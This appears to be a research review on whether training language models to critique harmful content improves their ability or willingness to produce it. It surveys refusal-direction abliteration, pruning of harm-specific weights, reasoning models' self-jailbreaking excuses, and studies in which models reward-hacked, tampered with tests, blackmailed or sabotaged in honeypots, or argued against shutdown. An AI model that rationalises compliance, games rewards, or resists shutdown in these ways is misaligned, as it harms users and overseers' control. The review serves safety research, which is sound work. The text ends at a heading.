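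Researchers disagree about the cause. Qwen may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Another possible cause is clipping, which limits how far a single update can change a model. Clipping may reinforce whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training with clipping and random rewards mainly changes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible words.

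What a model has already learned clearly affects the results. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two saved versions of one OLMo-2 model trained on the same answers with the same random rewards but produced different results. *Checking the Checkers* also cites evidence that some models outside the Qwen family can gain from random rewards, so using another family reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it.

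The main result of *Critique Fine-Tuning* comes from the same model that responds so well to random rewards. Some of its 19.3-point gain may therefore not have depended on the information in the critiques. But not every kind of training helped this model, since training on the original answers lowered its score. Critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini also helped less than GPT-4o's, so their content probably mattered. A better test would pair each critique with a solution it wasn't written for and measure how much of the gain remained.

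The results from other model families are smaller but easier to trust. Training on critiques improved DeepSeek-Math-7B by 7.2 points, 3.5 more than training on GPT-4o's answers did. In the single-problem study, critiques raised a 3B Llama model's score from 17.5% to 21.7%, while correct solutions to the same problem lowered it to 15.4%. The single-problem critiques also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2025 from 10.8% to 14.6%, or about one more question out of 30.

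The self-verification result is harder to assess because all the models were Qwen and nobody tried random verdicts. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that random rewards did little for a Qwen mathematics model with earlier instruction training, which somewhat supports the self-verification result. On AIME 2025, however, the 7B model scored 11.7% after learning to judge and 18.1% after learning to solve. The two methods matched overall only because judging did better on older tests such as MATH-500, which Qwen may have memorised. The AIME result is also uncertain because the test has only 30 questions.

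Among the vision results, the objection applies least to Llama's 1.2-point gain. It is also somewhat weaker for Qwen's three-point gain, because rewards unrelated to answer quality produced so little improvement in the format experiment. However, the researchers did not try random preferences, which might have had a different effect. Learning to judge probably does improve producing, by roughly one to seven points in the cleaner experiments.

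### From mathematics to harmful content

In all these experiments, the model learned to judge whether an answer was correct or how good it was, so the results are relevant to effectiveness-focused critiques, not harm-focused ones.

Judging a mathematical solution involves much of the same work as producing it. A model has to do some algebra to check a line of algebra, so rewarding correct verdicts indirectly rewards good algebra. Recognising a harmful text can involve much less of the work of writing one. For example, a model can spot a scam letter by its request for bank details without being able to write a more persuasive one. Judging and writing should overlap more when the model has to rate how persuasive the letter is.

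Ratings of that kind are also hard to get right. Chen and colleagues had a program that could check every answer, but a developer won't send out thousands of scam letters to find out which ones work, so the critic would have to learn from the guesses of people or other models. Computer code is an important exception, because a developer can run it and see what happens.

Their method also discarded every problem on which all of a model's attempts had failed, so the model trained only on problems it had solved at least once. If the same holds for harmful tasks, verdicts would make a model more reliable at tasks it sometimes manages and do little for those it can't do at all. One likely reason for complete failure is missing facts, which a verdict does not supply.

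Some of the improvement was general, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 31.0% to 39.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, after critique training. Better general reasoning would presumably help with harmful tasks too, but many other kinds of training would have the same effect, so this gain would not be a reason to avoid training on critiques of harmful text in particular.

The random-reward results weaken the evidence that judging teaches a model anything, but they still leave a safety concern, because they suggest that some models have considerable ability that almost any training on the right kind of text can draw out. The models in those experiments were writing solutions, whereas a critic writes critiques, so the risk depends on how closely a critic's reasoning resembles planning a harmful act. If the resemblance is close, keeping the verdicts vague may not prevent leakage.

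Models with more reasoning training gained less. When ThinkLite-VL trained on the 40,000 image comparisons, it improved by 1.5 points, about half as much as the model it was built from. Current models have had far more reasoning training, so training them on critiques of mathematics might now add very little. Harmful tasks could be different, because developers train models heavily on mathematics but teach them to refuse harmful requests. Models may therefore have had relatively little practice at writing harmful content, leaving more ability for critique training to draw out, though this is only a guess.

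## Whether explaining harm and producing it use the same parts of the model

Learning to judge mathematics helps a model produce it, probably because both tasks involve doing the algebra. Explaining why a phishing email is dangerous and writing a convincing one might overlap in the same way, or hardly at all. If a model relies on the same weights for both, training that improves its explanations could easily improve its phishing emails too. Researchers have studied this by measuring activity inside models and by removing small parts to see which abilities get worse.

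### Activations and directions

A model's weights are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. When the model reads a text, each layer uses its weights to compute a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion weights and 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 activations per token.

A direction is a pattern of change in such a list that goes with some property of the text. To find a direction for French, a researcher could average a model's activations over many French sentences and subtract the average over English ones. With lists of two numbers, averages of (5, 2) for French and (1, 2) for English would give the direction (4, 0). Researchers can then add the direction to the activations while the model is running, which they call steering. If the model starts answering in French, the direction affects the language and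 doesn't merely accompany it.

Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and a cosine near 0 means the activations can change along one without changing along the other.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a direction that largely controls whether a model refuses. Steering a model along it made the model refuse harmless requests, while disabling it made the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues measured the effect of disabling the direction in Llama-2-7B-chat, which normally refused every harmful question in their test. The modified model refused only about 21% of them, while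 its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed (from 47.5% to 46.8%). Disabling refusal is therefore a useful way to test what a model can do when it doesn't decline.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the refusal direction. They examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes some formatting markers after the request. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. When the model went on to accept a harmful request, its activations fell with those of other harmful requests at the first position and with those of accepted requests at the second. The researchers derived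 a separate harmfulness direction from the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request.

Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make it refuse. To tell the two directions apart, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" after a harmless request. The model normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

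Only the change to "Certainly" is convincing evidence here. Models also use "No" to refuse, so a push towards refusal could produce that answer however the model had classified the request, but it would be unlikely to produce agreement. The effect may not occur in every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the test on newer models and found that the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter version of the test that used random directions for comparison.

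Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that this had little effect on the models' internal judgement of harm. A model can therefore become much more willing to comply without losing its ability to recognise harm. The relationship between the two directions can also be changed, and *HARC* (2026) presents a form of fine-tuning that deliberately ties them together.

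### How much of a model's moral knowledge affects refusal

Recognising that a request is harmful is a small part of explaining why it is harmful. A good explanation draws on broader moral knowledge, such as who would suffer and whether they consented. Reblitz-Richardson also examined how much of this knowledge affects refusal in four models.

Most of the work used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published saved versions from throughout its training. The directions that distinguish moral stories from neutral ones were almost fully formed by the end of pretraining, but the refusal direction was not. Its closest counterpart in the pretrained model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the final version, so later training must have built most of it.

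Reblitz-Richardson then took 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements and transferred part of the activations from one request to the other. Transferring one moral direction reproduced 5% of the full effect on the model's moral judgement, and transferring 16 reproduced 66%. For refusal, the figure reached 27% with three directions and then stopped rising. Most of the information behind OLMo's refusals apparently came from a narrow signal of harm, largely outside its general moral knowledge. With so few pairs, however, the uncertainty range for the gap between judgement and refusal included zero.

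In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the transfer reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so the model's refusals seemed to depend on moral content as broadly as its judgements did. Disabling refusal also lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgement from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions made almost no difference. In OLMo, disabling refusal lowered accuracy only from 75% to 73%. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.16, but Reblitz-Richardson did not run the transfer experiment on it.

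The separation between judging harm and refusing it therefore varies from model to model. These experiments also don't examine what happens after a model decides to answer, and its ability to produce harmful content depends on that.

### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied production directly. They looked for weights that a model needs for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones, removed them, and tested whether it could still explain why a request was harmful. The procedure went as follows:

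1. They collected 412 harmful requests with answers from a version of the model whose refusal they had disabled, and 412 ordinary instructions with ordinary answers.
2. For each weight W, they calculated an importance score on the harmful answers, I = W × ∂L/∂W. Here L is the loss on the answer, −log P(answer | request), and ∂L/∂W is the gradient, or how quickly the loss rises as the weight increases.
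3. They listed the weights with the most negative scores, which are the ones that help the model write the harmful answers.
4. They made a second list of weights that mattered for the ordinary answers, in whichever direction.
5. They crossed every weight on the ordinary list off the harmful list and set the remaining ones to zero.

The score estimates how the loss would change if a weight were set to zero. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, then I = −0.1. Setting that weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and, with natural logarithms, make the harmful answer about 10% less likely. A single weight in a real model has a far smaller effect. The estimate also ignores how weights interact, so the researchers still had to remove the weights and measure the result.

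The researchers removed between about 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an eight-billion-weight model. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size did almost nothing. The selected weights affected more than one type of harm. When the researchers removed weights they had found using only malware answers, hate speech and instructions for physical harm also fell sharply.

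Orgad and colleagues measured harmful output with StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024), an automatic grader that scores answers from 0 to 1. Refusals score 0, as do replies that comply but contain nothing useful. Answers that comply and give specific, relevant information score high. The score depends on both willingness and ability, so the researchers tested the models in conditions designed to get past their refusals. An average score can also mislead. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports a low average that came from a mixture of compliant and incoherent replies.

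The table shows how two of the models performed before and after the removal.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-14B before | Qwen2.5-14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.18 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests recognised as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Benign requests wrongly called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
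| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

Harmful output almost disappeared, but most of the ability to explain harm remained. This is the strongest evidence so far that producing harm and explaining it depend on different parts of a model.

The drop in harmful output overstates the loss of ability, though, because in these tests the models could still break off an answer and refuse, and the removal had made them much more inclined to do so. Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. When the researchers also disabled refusal and used a different set of harmful requests, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. Under the same conditions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.13 after the removal and the larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.46. Llama had clearly lost some ability, and its answers were often incoherent, but part of its earlier drop to 0.04 occurred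 because it was less willing to answer.

### How well the models could still explain harm

To get the explanations, the researchers asked a model to analyse why a harmful request was harmful, without answering it. Another model graded the analysis on whether it covered the main dangers, identified them correctly and set them out clearly.

After the removal, both models refused nearly all requests for these analyses. Before it, Llama had refused half of them and Qwen only 1%. The researchers therefore supplied the first ten tokens of an explanation and graded what the model wrote next. The scores of 4.18 and 3.9 show that the ability remained, but someone using the altered models normally would rarely have seen it.

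The grading scale starts at 1, so Llama's decline from 4.6 to 4.18 is a loss of about 12% of its marks above the minimum. Qwen lost about 28%. Some of this may be general damage, since both models also became slightly worse at trivia. But Qwen's loss is large enough that explaining harm and producing it may use some of the same parts of that model.

The false alarms are another sign that the removal was not perfectly clean. Llama could still recognise harmful requests, but it had become worse at recognising harmless ones. It wrongly labelled as harmful 32% of the benign counterparts that the researchers had generated for comparison. A critic with this fault would flag many good answers.

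Orgad and colleagues also repeated the weight search for each of four abilities: producing harmful answers, refusing, explaining harm and detecting it. They compared the resulting sets with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights that two sets share by the number that appear in either. Every pair scored below 0.033, so two sets of 1,000 weights would share fewer than 64.

The low overlap is partly a product of the method. Before comparing the sets, the researchers excluded every weight that mattered much for ordinary answers. If explaining and producing harm both rely on the weights that a model uses to write clear English or recall how banks work, those weights would not appear in either set. For Llama, the harmful list started with the top 0.004% of weights, but the researchers removed at most about 0.001%, so most of the top-ranked weights must also have been important for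 ordinary answers. The experiment shows that producing harm needs a small set of weights that explaining it mostly doesn't, but not that the two abilities are separate as a whole.

### Removing the weights behind explanations

Removing the weights that Qwen2.5-14B uses to explain harm lowered the quality of its explanations from 5.0 to 3.7 but raised its harmful output from 0.17 to 0.51. If explaining harm gave the model some of its ability to produce it, harmful output should have fallen.

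This probably wasn't a gain in ability. With refusal disabled and its explanation weights intact, the same model scored between 0.64 and 0.78, so it could already produce harmful answers at least as good. In the condition that gave 0.17, the model could still catch itself and refuse, but it seems to have done so less often without the explanation weights. Orgad and colleagues conclude that these weights partly support refusal. If so, training a model to explain harm might make its refusals more reliable, although removing weights can't show what adding training would do.

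Disabling refusal also made explanations worse, which fits the idea that refusal and explanation are connected. In one version of this test, Qwen's explanation score dropped to 2.4. Its writing was still fairly fluent, but its reasons made little sense. When asked why a request about pirating software was harmful, it wrote that "pirate software" was ambiguous and might refer to games about pirates. For a request about hacking a government database, it cited supposed spelling mistakes. The same model could still write harmful answers fluently, which is further evidence that producing harmful content does not depend on understanding why it is wrong.

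Llama's results were much less clear. Removing its explanation weights lowered the quality of its explanations to 1.2, close to the minimum, but also lowered harmful output to 0.03. Both kinds of text became largely incoherent, while its answers to trivia questions remained fluent. Llama may therefore need certain weights to write about harmful subjects at all, whether to condemn them or to help with them. If critique training strengthened those weights, it could make Llama better at both. The result is also consistent with less specific damage to the model, and the researchers could not find a way to remove Llama's ability to detect harm without ruining the rest of the model.

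### Why separate weights do not rule out a leak

Orgad and colleagues tried the same procedure on factual knowledge, using the weights that models needed to answer trivia questions. This time they found no clean separation, because harmful output declined roughly in step with knowledge of trivia. Harmful answers evidently depend on general knowledge, or on whatever parts of the model retrieve it. A critique that teaches a model a new fact could therefore add to the knowledge it uses both to explain harm and to produce it, even if each task also has weights of its own.

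The knowledge behind the harmful answers also survived the removal. Fine-tuning on only 30 harmful examples restored much of the models' harmful output. Removing these weights is therefore different from unlearning, which aims to erase the knowledge. But the recovery was incomplete. When asked to design a tool for generating fake business reviews, the original Llama model described a full set of features, while the altered and retrained one gave only a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored these answers 0.95 and 0.81, so its scores largely failed to reflect the difference. A second grader, which rated how useful an answer would be to someone with bad intentions, gave the retrained models lower scores than their unaltered counterparts.

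The separation also seems to result from training. In the pretrained-only version of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful output could be cut by at most 48% before accuracy on trivia fell by more than five percentage points. In the finished chat model, it could be cut by 92% within the same limit. In OLMo-3, with refusal disabled and a limit of ten points on the loss in trivia accuracy, the possible reduction was 39% after supervised fine-tuning and 94% after the next stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers to worse ones. Model size mattered as well. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights showed no useful separation, while those with 14 and 32 billion showed the most.

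If training can create the separation, further training might strengthen it or blur it. The separation became much clearer during preference training in OLMo, which is mildly encouraging because preference training is a form of learning from judgements. But Orgad and colleagues point out that they didn't control the training, so something else about that stage could be responsible. They also didn't test what happens when a model learns to write the judgements itself.

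It is still uncertain where in the model harmful output arises. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) ran small Qwen and Llama models on pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless. They replaced activations from the harmful prompt with those from the harmless one and measured the change in the model's predictions. They conclude that early layers detect whether a prompt is harmful and late layers drive the harmful reply. This would mean that models recognise harm and produce it in different layers. But when Orgad and colleagues removed only the harmful-answer weights in the second half of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful output didn't fall. Removing the harmful-answer weights from a band of 16 layers, nearly all in the first half, was as effective as removing the whole set.

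The difference may come from what each group measured. Ganguli and Moraffah looked at next-token predictions, which at the start of a reply mostly reflect whether the model will comply. Orgad and colleagues graded whole answers, so their result is more relevant to ability. On that evidence, the weights behind harmful answers are spread over a large part of the model, with no obvious boundary that would keep critique training from changing them.

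The biggest limitation of these experiments as evidence about leakage is the type of explanation they tested. The models explained why requests were harmful, not what was wrong with detailed harmful answers. Asked about a request for phishing emails, a model can write about fraud and stolen passwords without considering how such an email works. This is close to a harm-focused critique. An effectiveness-focused critique of an actual phishing email would have to say whether the recipient would believe it and how to make it more convincing, which is much closer to writing one. The weights that Orgad and colleagues removed might well matter for this second kind of critique.

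The experiments also only removed abilities. Removing weights shows which ones an ability currently depends on, but critique training would adjust weights throughout the model, including the general ones that were deliberately protected from removal. Nobody seems to have trained a model to explain harm better and then checked whether it also became better at producing harm. A fairly simple follow-up would be to train a model on critiques of harmful answers and measure how much the training changes the weights that Orgad and colleagues identified.

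### Training models to refuse with reasons

The closest work to training models to explain harm better is Abu Shairah and colleagues' study of what they call extended refusals. They suspected that the refusal direction is so easy to disable because models learn to refuse in short, repetitive phrases, so they had GPT-4o write longer replies to 4,289 harmful requests. Each reply gave a neutral overview of the topic, refused, and then gave an ethical reason for refusing. Asked about faking email addresses for phishing, for example, GPT-4o explained what email spoofing is, declined to give techniques, and mentioned identity theft and financial loss. The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on these replies and 5,711 ordinary ones.

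The training barely changed how often the models refused under normal conditions, because they already refused nearly every harmful request. With the refusal direction disabled, the training made a very large difference.

| Model | Refusals with the direction disabled, original model | Refusals with the direction disabled, after extended-refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 20.7% | 92.7% |
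| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

Abu Shairah and colleagues believe that the longer replies spread refusal over many directions, so disabling one of them no longer has much effect. The side effects support this. Disabling the direction left the original models' writing fully coherent, but it lowered the retrained Llama model's coherence to 89% and its MMLU score by almost five points. Refusal appears to have become entangled with the model's general abilities.

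Their other evidence is less consistent. They measured the distance between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and argue that the retrained models kept refusing because disabling the direction shrank this distance less than in the original models. It did shrink less, but the retrained Llama model started with a much smaller distance than the original. With the direction disabled, the distance was 61 in the retrained Llama model and 83 in the original, yet the retrained one refused far more often, so the distance alone can't explain the difference in refusals.

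It's also unclear which part of the extended refusals had the effect, because Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test the neutral overview at the start and the reason separately. Reasons alone may not have been enough, because they are already common in safety training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that most refusals in a sample from a widely used set of safety examples included a reason. The overview, which delays the refusal itself, is more unusual. Truong, in *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, is sceptical of existing defences in general and argues that they don't address how easily someone can find the refusal direction.

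The overview is the part of the response most relevant to leakage. A reason such as "phishing leads to identity theft" describes the harm and teaches a model little about phishing. An overview outlines how the activity works, and the training applies loss to every word of it. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured refusal, coherence and general knowledge, but not the quality of the models' harmful answers when they complied.

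That result also makes this harder to measure. If training on detailed reasons makes refusal harder to disable, a critique-trained model may keep refusing in a test meant to suppress refusal. Its harmful output would then score close to zero even if its ability to produce harm had grown.

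## How learning to give reasons changes a model's willingness to comply

The attack success rate on an ordinary safety test, like the combined score described earlier, can rise because a model has become more willing to comply, even if its answers are no better. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, for example, Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach count even vague guidance on carrying out a harmful request as a success.

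Critique training teaches a model to give reasons, and reasons can change willingness a great deal, in either direction.

### Training on the reasons for good behaviour

The best-known success is Anthropic's May 2026 study, in which Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude from misbehaving when working as an autonomous agent. They tested it on the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios mentioned earlier, which are known as honeypots because they tempt a model to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

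The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios, keeping only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction that told the model, among other things, to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about its uncertainty. They again kept only transcripts that showed good behaviour, and they deleted the instruction before training. The best version of the instruction reduced the rate to about 3%.

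Both sets of transcripts showed the assistant doing the right thing, so the improvement must have come from something else in the text. In one transcript from the first set, an assistant that handles fishing-boat repairs spends most of its analysis on a rival system's safety record and rules out sabotage in two sentences. In one from the second, an assistant explains that changing its performance data would be falsification, admits that the measure is unfair, and decides to object openly. These explanations appeared in the visible reply because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning. The difference in results also held when every set contained 8,000 transcripts.

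Training on about 85 million tokens of such scenarios reduced the rate to about 1%. Training on three million tokens of Claude's advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked equally well. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to relax the limits on automated defences. Claude declines to name a figure and suggests first finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour.

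Kutasov and colleagues then removed steps from the process that produced the advice. Without the step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, it was 19%, not far below the model's starting rate. The model that wrote the unrevised replies had already been instructed to follow the constitution, so training on fairly principled drafts taught the trained model very little.

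This ablation shows that the quality of the replies matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, since a rewrite can change the advice as well as the explanation for it. The honeypot comparison is better evidence about reasons because the filter kept the assistant's choice the same in both sets.

The study reports no test of hazardous ability. Its results cover the honeypots, the automated audit, and how well the models knew and followed the constitution. Sonnet 4 could have learned something useful for attacking a power grid from advice about protecting one, without any effect on those scores.

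### How far the result holds elsewhere

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic trained directly on synthetic honeypots. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it behaved well in scenarios similar to those honeypots but misbehaved in unfamiliar ones more often than later models. *AM-Bench* (2026), an outside benchmark, gives some support, finding that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well and explained its situation fully in 85.4% of scenarios, compared with 99.5% for Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic changed many other things between the two models, so the benchmark can't show that the reasons caused the improvement.

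Some of the benefit of adding reasons may have little to do with what the reasons say. In a small experiment reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics answers that ended in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training answer began by stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But an irrelevant sentence in the same place, about the question belonging to a larger set, still raised it to 62.5%. The researchers have no explanation for this.

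Researchers also trained a model to argue against being shut down. Training on the replies that gave the most explicit first-person reasons for staying in operation produced the most self-preserving behaviour in new scenarios. Learning to give reasons for a behaviour apparently strengthens that behaviour, whether it is good or bad.

Training a model to give reasons can change its ability as well as its willingness to comply. The Qwen model's score on difficult science questions fell more after training on GPT-4.1's reasons than after training on its own. GPT-4.1's reasons also changed the Qwen model's behaviour more.

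### When reasoning makes a model more compliant

Yong and Bach found the opposite effect in nine open models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. The share of 313 harmful requests that they answered harmfully rose from under 5% before the reasoning training to between 60% and 95% after it. The s1.1 models, which started from Qwen2.5, showed this rise after training on only 1,000 science and puzzle problems.

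The reasoning models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests, they labelled 95–99% of them unsafe. In their reasoning, they often described a request as harmful or illegal, then supplied an innocent purpose or an exception the user had never mentioned. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It accounted for between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. Many of the answers therefore had some other cause.

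One direction in s1.1-7B's activations represents compliance, and another represents how harmful the model takes a request to be. The second resembles the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues had found in ordinary chat models. When the original Qwen model finished reading a harmful request, its activations pointed strongly away from compliance. After reasoning training, they pointed strongly towards it, so the model was already inclined to comply before it began writing.

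The excuses then made the model even more willing to comply. Across 102 examples that the researchers checked by hand, an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When the researchers made the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, compliance changed by only −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by 0.1. Steering the model towards perceiving more harm after an excuse made it refuse more often. This is good evidence that the excuses help cause compliance and don't just justify a decision already made. It also explains how a model can classify a request correctly and still answer it, since its perception of harm fades during the reasoning.

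Better reasoning could also have improved the models' harmful answers, but the attack success rate can't show this. The original models refused almost everything, so there were few earlier answers to compare. Most of the increase in attack success probably came from greater willingness to comply, because very little training reversed it. When the researchers added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to s1.1-7B's training, its attack success rate fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, while its scores on mathematics and science held up. In about 37% of the new model's safe replies, the reasoning still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway.

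An experiment on communication between models shows even more clearly that willingness can change by itself. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers used only harmless tasks to train a link that passes one model's internal activations to another, leaving the receiving model's weights unchanged. The link lowered the probability that the receiving model would begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal from 0.820 to 0.289. Supplying the first five tokens of a refusal reduced the compliance score from 31.1% to zero. The researchers suggest that harmless training always rewards doing the task and never rewards opening with a refusal. The same explanation would fit mathematics training and might fit training a critic, since critiquing is also a task to carry out.

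### Training on descriptions of bad behaviour

A critic reads and writes a great deal about bad behaviour, and descriptions of behaviour can change what a model does even when they contain no demonstrations. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary experiment at Anthropic on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by violating the intent of a task. The researchers had Claude write two sets of fictional documents, one claiming that Claude always hacks its rewards when it can and the other claiming that it never does. They trained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks in which cheating could earn a high score.

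| Model | Reward hacking before | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| A Haiku model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Both sets used words about reward hacking roughly equally often, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. The documents' claims about Claude mattered more. But one smaller model didn't hack more after the "always" documents, and another didn't hack less after the "never" documents.

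The "always" documents also made a rare and more serious form of cheating slightly more common. In coding tasks, the Haiku model tried to replace the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, up from 0.02%. The prompt described the weakness, so the model didn't need new knowledge to exploit it. The model also got a little worse at ordinary programming after the document training, which is another sign that the extra cheating came from greater willingness, not greater skill.

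More realistic training afterwards removed the rise in test tampering and most of the rise in deception, but some milder effects remained. The documents totalled 92 to 150 million tokens, far more concentrated than anything about a model that would normally appear in its training data.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. When about 1% of the training text was documents about misbehaving AI systems, the model chose the bad action 51% of the time, up from 45% without them. Documents about well-behaved systems lowered the rate to 9%. The harmful effect did not extend to questions that the added documents did not cover. After ordinary safety training, the model trained on the misbehaviour documents chose the bad action less often than the model trained without extra documents. Tice and colleagues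 suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training.

### Whose conduct, what conclusion, and whether the model learns to refuse

The experiments differ in three ways that also matter for critiques.

| Training text | Whose conduct it analyses | Conclusion | Does it teach refusal or restraint? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots with good reasons (Kutasov and colleagues) | The assistant's | Do not take the bait | Yes | Misbehaviour fell from 22% to about 3% |
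| Advice on dilemmas (Kutasov and colleagues) | A user's | Choose an ethical course | Yes | Misbehaviour fell to about 1% |
| "Never" documents (Hu and colleagues) | Claude's | Claude does not hack | Not directly | Haiku's hacking fell from 4.1% to 2.9% |
| "Always" documents (Hu and colleagues) | Claude's | Claude hacks | No | Haiku's hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2% |
| Mathematics, science and code (Yong and Bach) | Nobody's | None about harm | No | Harmful answers rose from under 5% to 60–95% |

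Whose conduct the training text analyses seems to matter least, since training on reasons about a user's choices improved the assistant's own behaviour. The text's conclusion matters more. However, the reasoning models' training text contained no conclusion about harm. These models reached a permissive conclusion on their own, and nothing in that training had rewarded them for refusing.

A model can learn to decline harmful requests without being trained on the words of a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. In one version of the training, the replies to harmful requests gave a standard refusal followed by a reason, and in another they gave only the reason. With reasons alone, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% and 6% of harmful requests on two tests, compared with 2% on both when the training included refusals.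 It also answered 71% of one set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 39%. For example, it gave simple steps for blowing up a balloon, which the version trained with refusals wouldn't explain.

This is encouraging for training on harm-focused explanations, but the explanations replaced the answer, so every example still taught the model to refuse the user's request. A critique usually follows a harmful answer and replies to a request for a critique, so it doesn't teach the model to refuse.

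Later training may also override good reasons. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught versions of gpt-oss-20b the same rules with different justifications, or with none. They then rewarded the models for breaking the rules in certain situations. The models learned to break the rules, and the justifications made little difference. The models preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. The original model had not learned this set of rules, so it may have had less to argue about. Even so, a model that has learned to reason about rules can use that skill to find exceptions.

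### What follows for critiques of a model's own harmful outputs

Harm-focused critiques of a model's own outputs resemble the most successful training texts, which also analysed conduct and concluded that it was wrong. On that evidence, the critiques should make a model less willing to cause harm, particularly if the developer also trains it on the better answer, as Anthropic did with its advice data.

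Training on critiques alone is less certain to help. During this training, the model always critiques the text it is given, however unpleasant, and is never rewarded for declining. Thousands of such examples might have the same effect as training on mathematics problems and leave the model better at judging harm but less likely to refuse. Mixing in some refusals would probably prevent much of the drop in refusals, as it did for s1.1-7B.

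Critiques of a model's own outputs also include the claim that the model gives harmful answers. The "always" documents contained a similar claim about Claude and increased the behaviour they described. Unlike those documents, a critique expresses disapproval, but warnings don't reliably stop a model from absorbing a text's content. Describing the output as an assistant's mistake, without saying that the model tends to make it, might avoid the problem. No experiment appears to have compared the two wordings.

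Critiques that focus on effectiveness are the most likely to make a model more willing to help with harm. They fault a harmful plan because it would fail, which implies that a better plan would be acceptable, and they give no reason to refuse. They are also the most likely to improve the model's ability, so a higher attack success rate after such training could come from greater willingness, greater ability, or both.

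## What unlearning and data filtering show about judging without knowing

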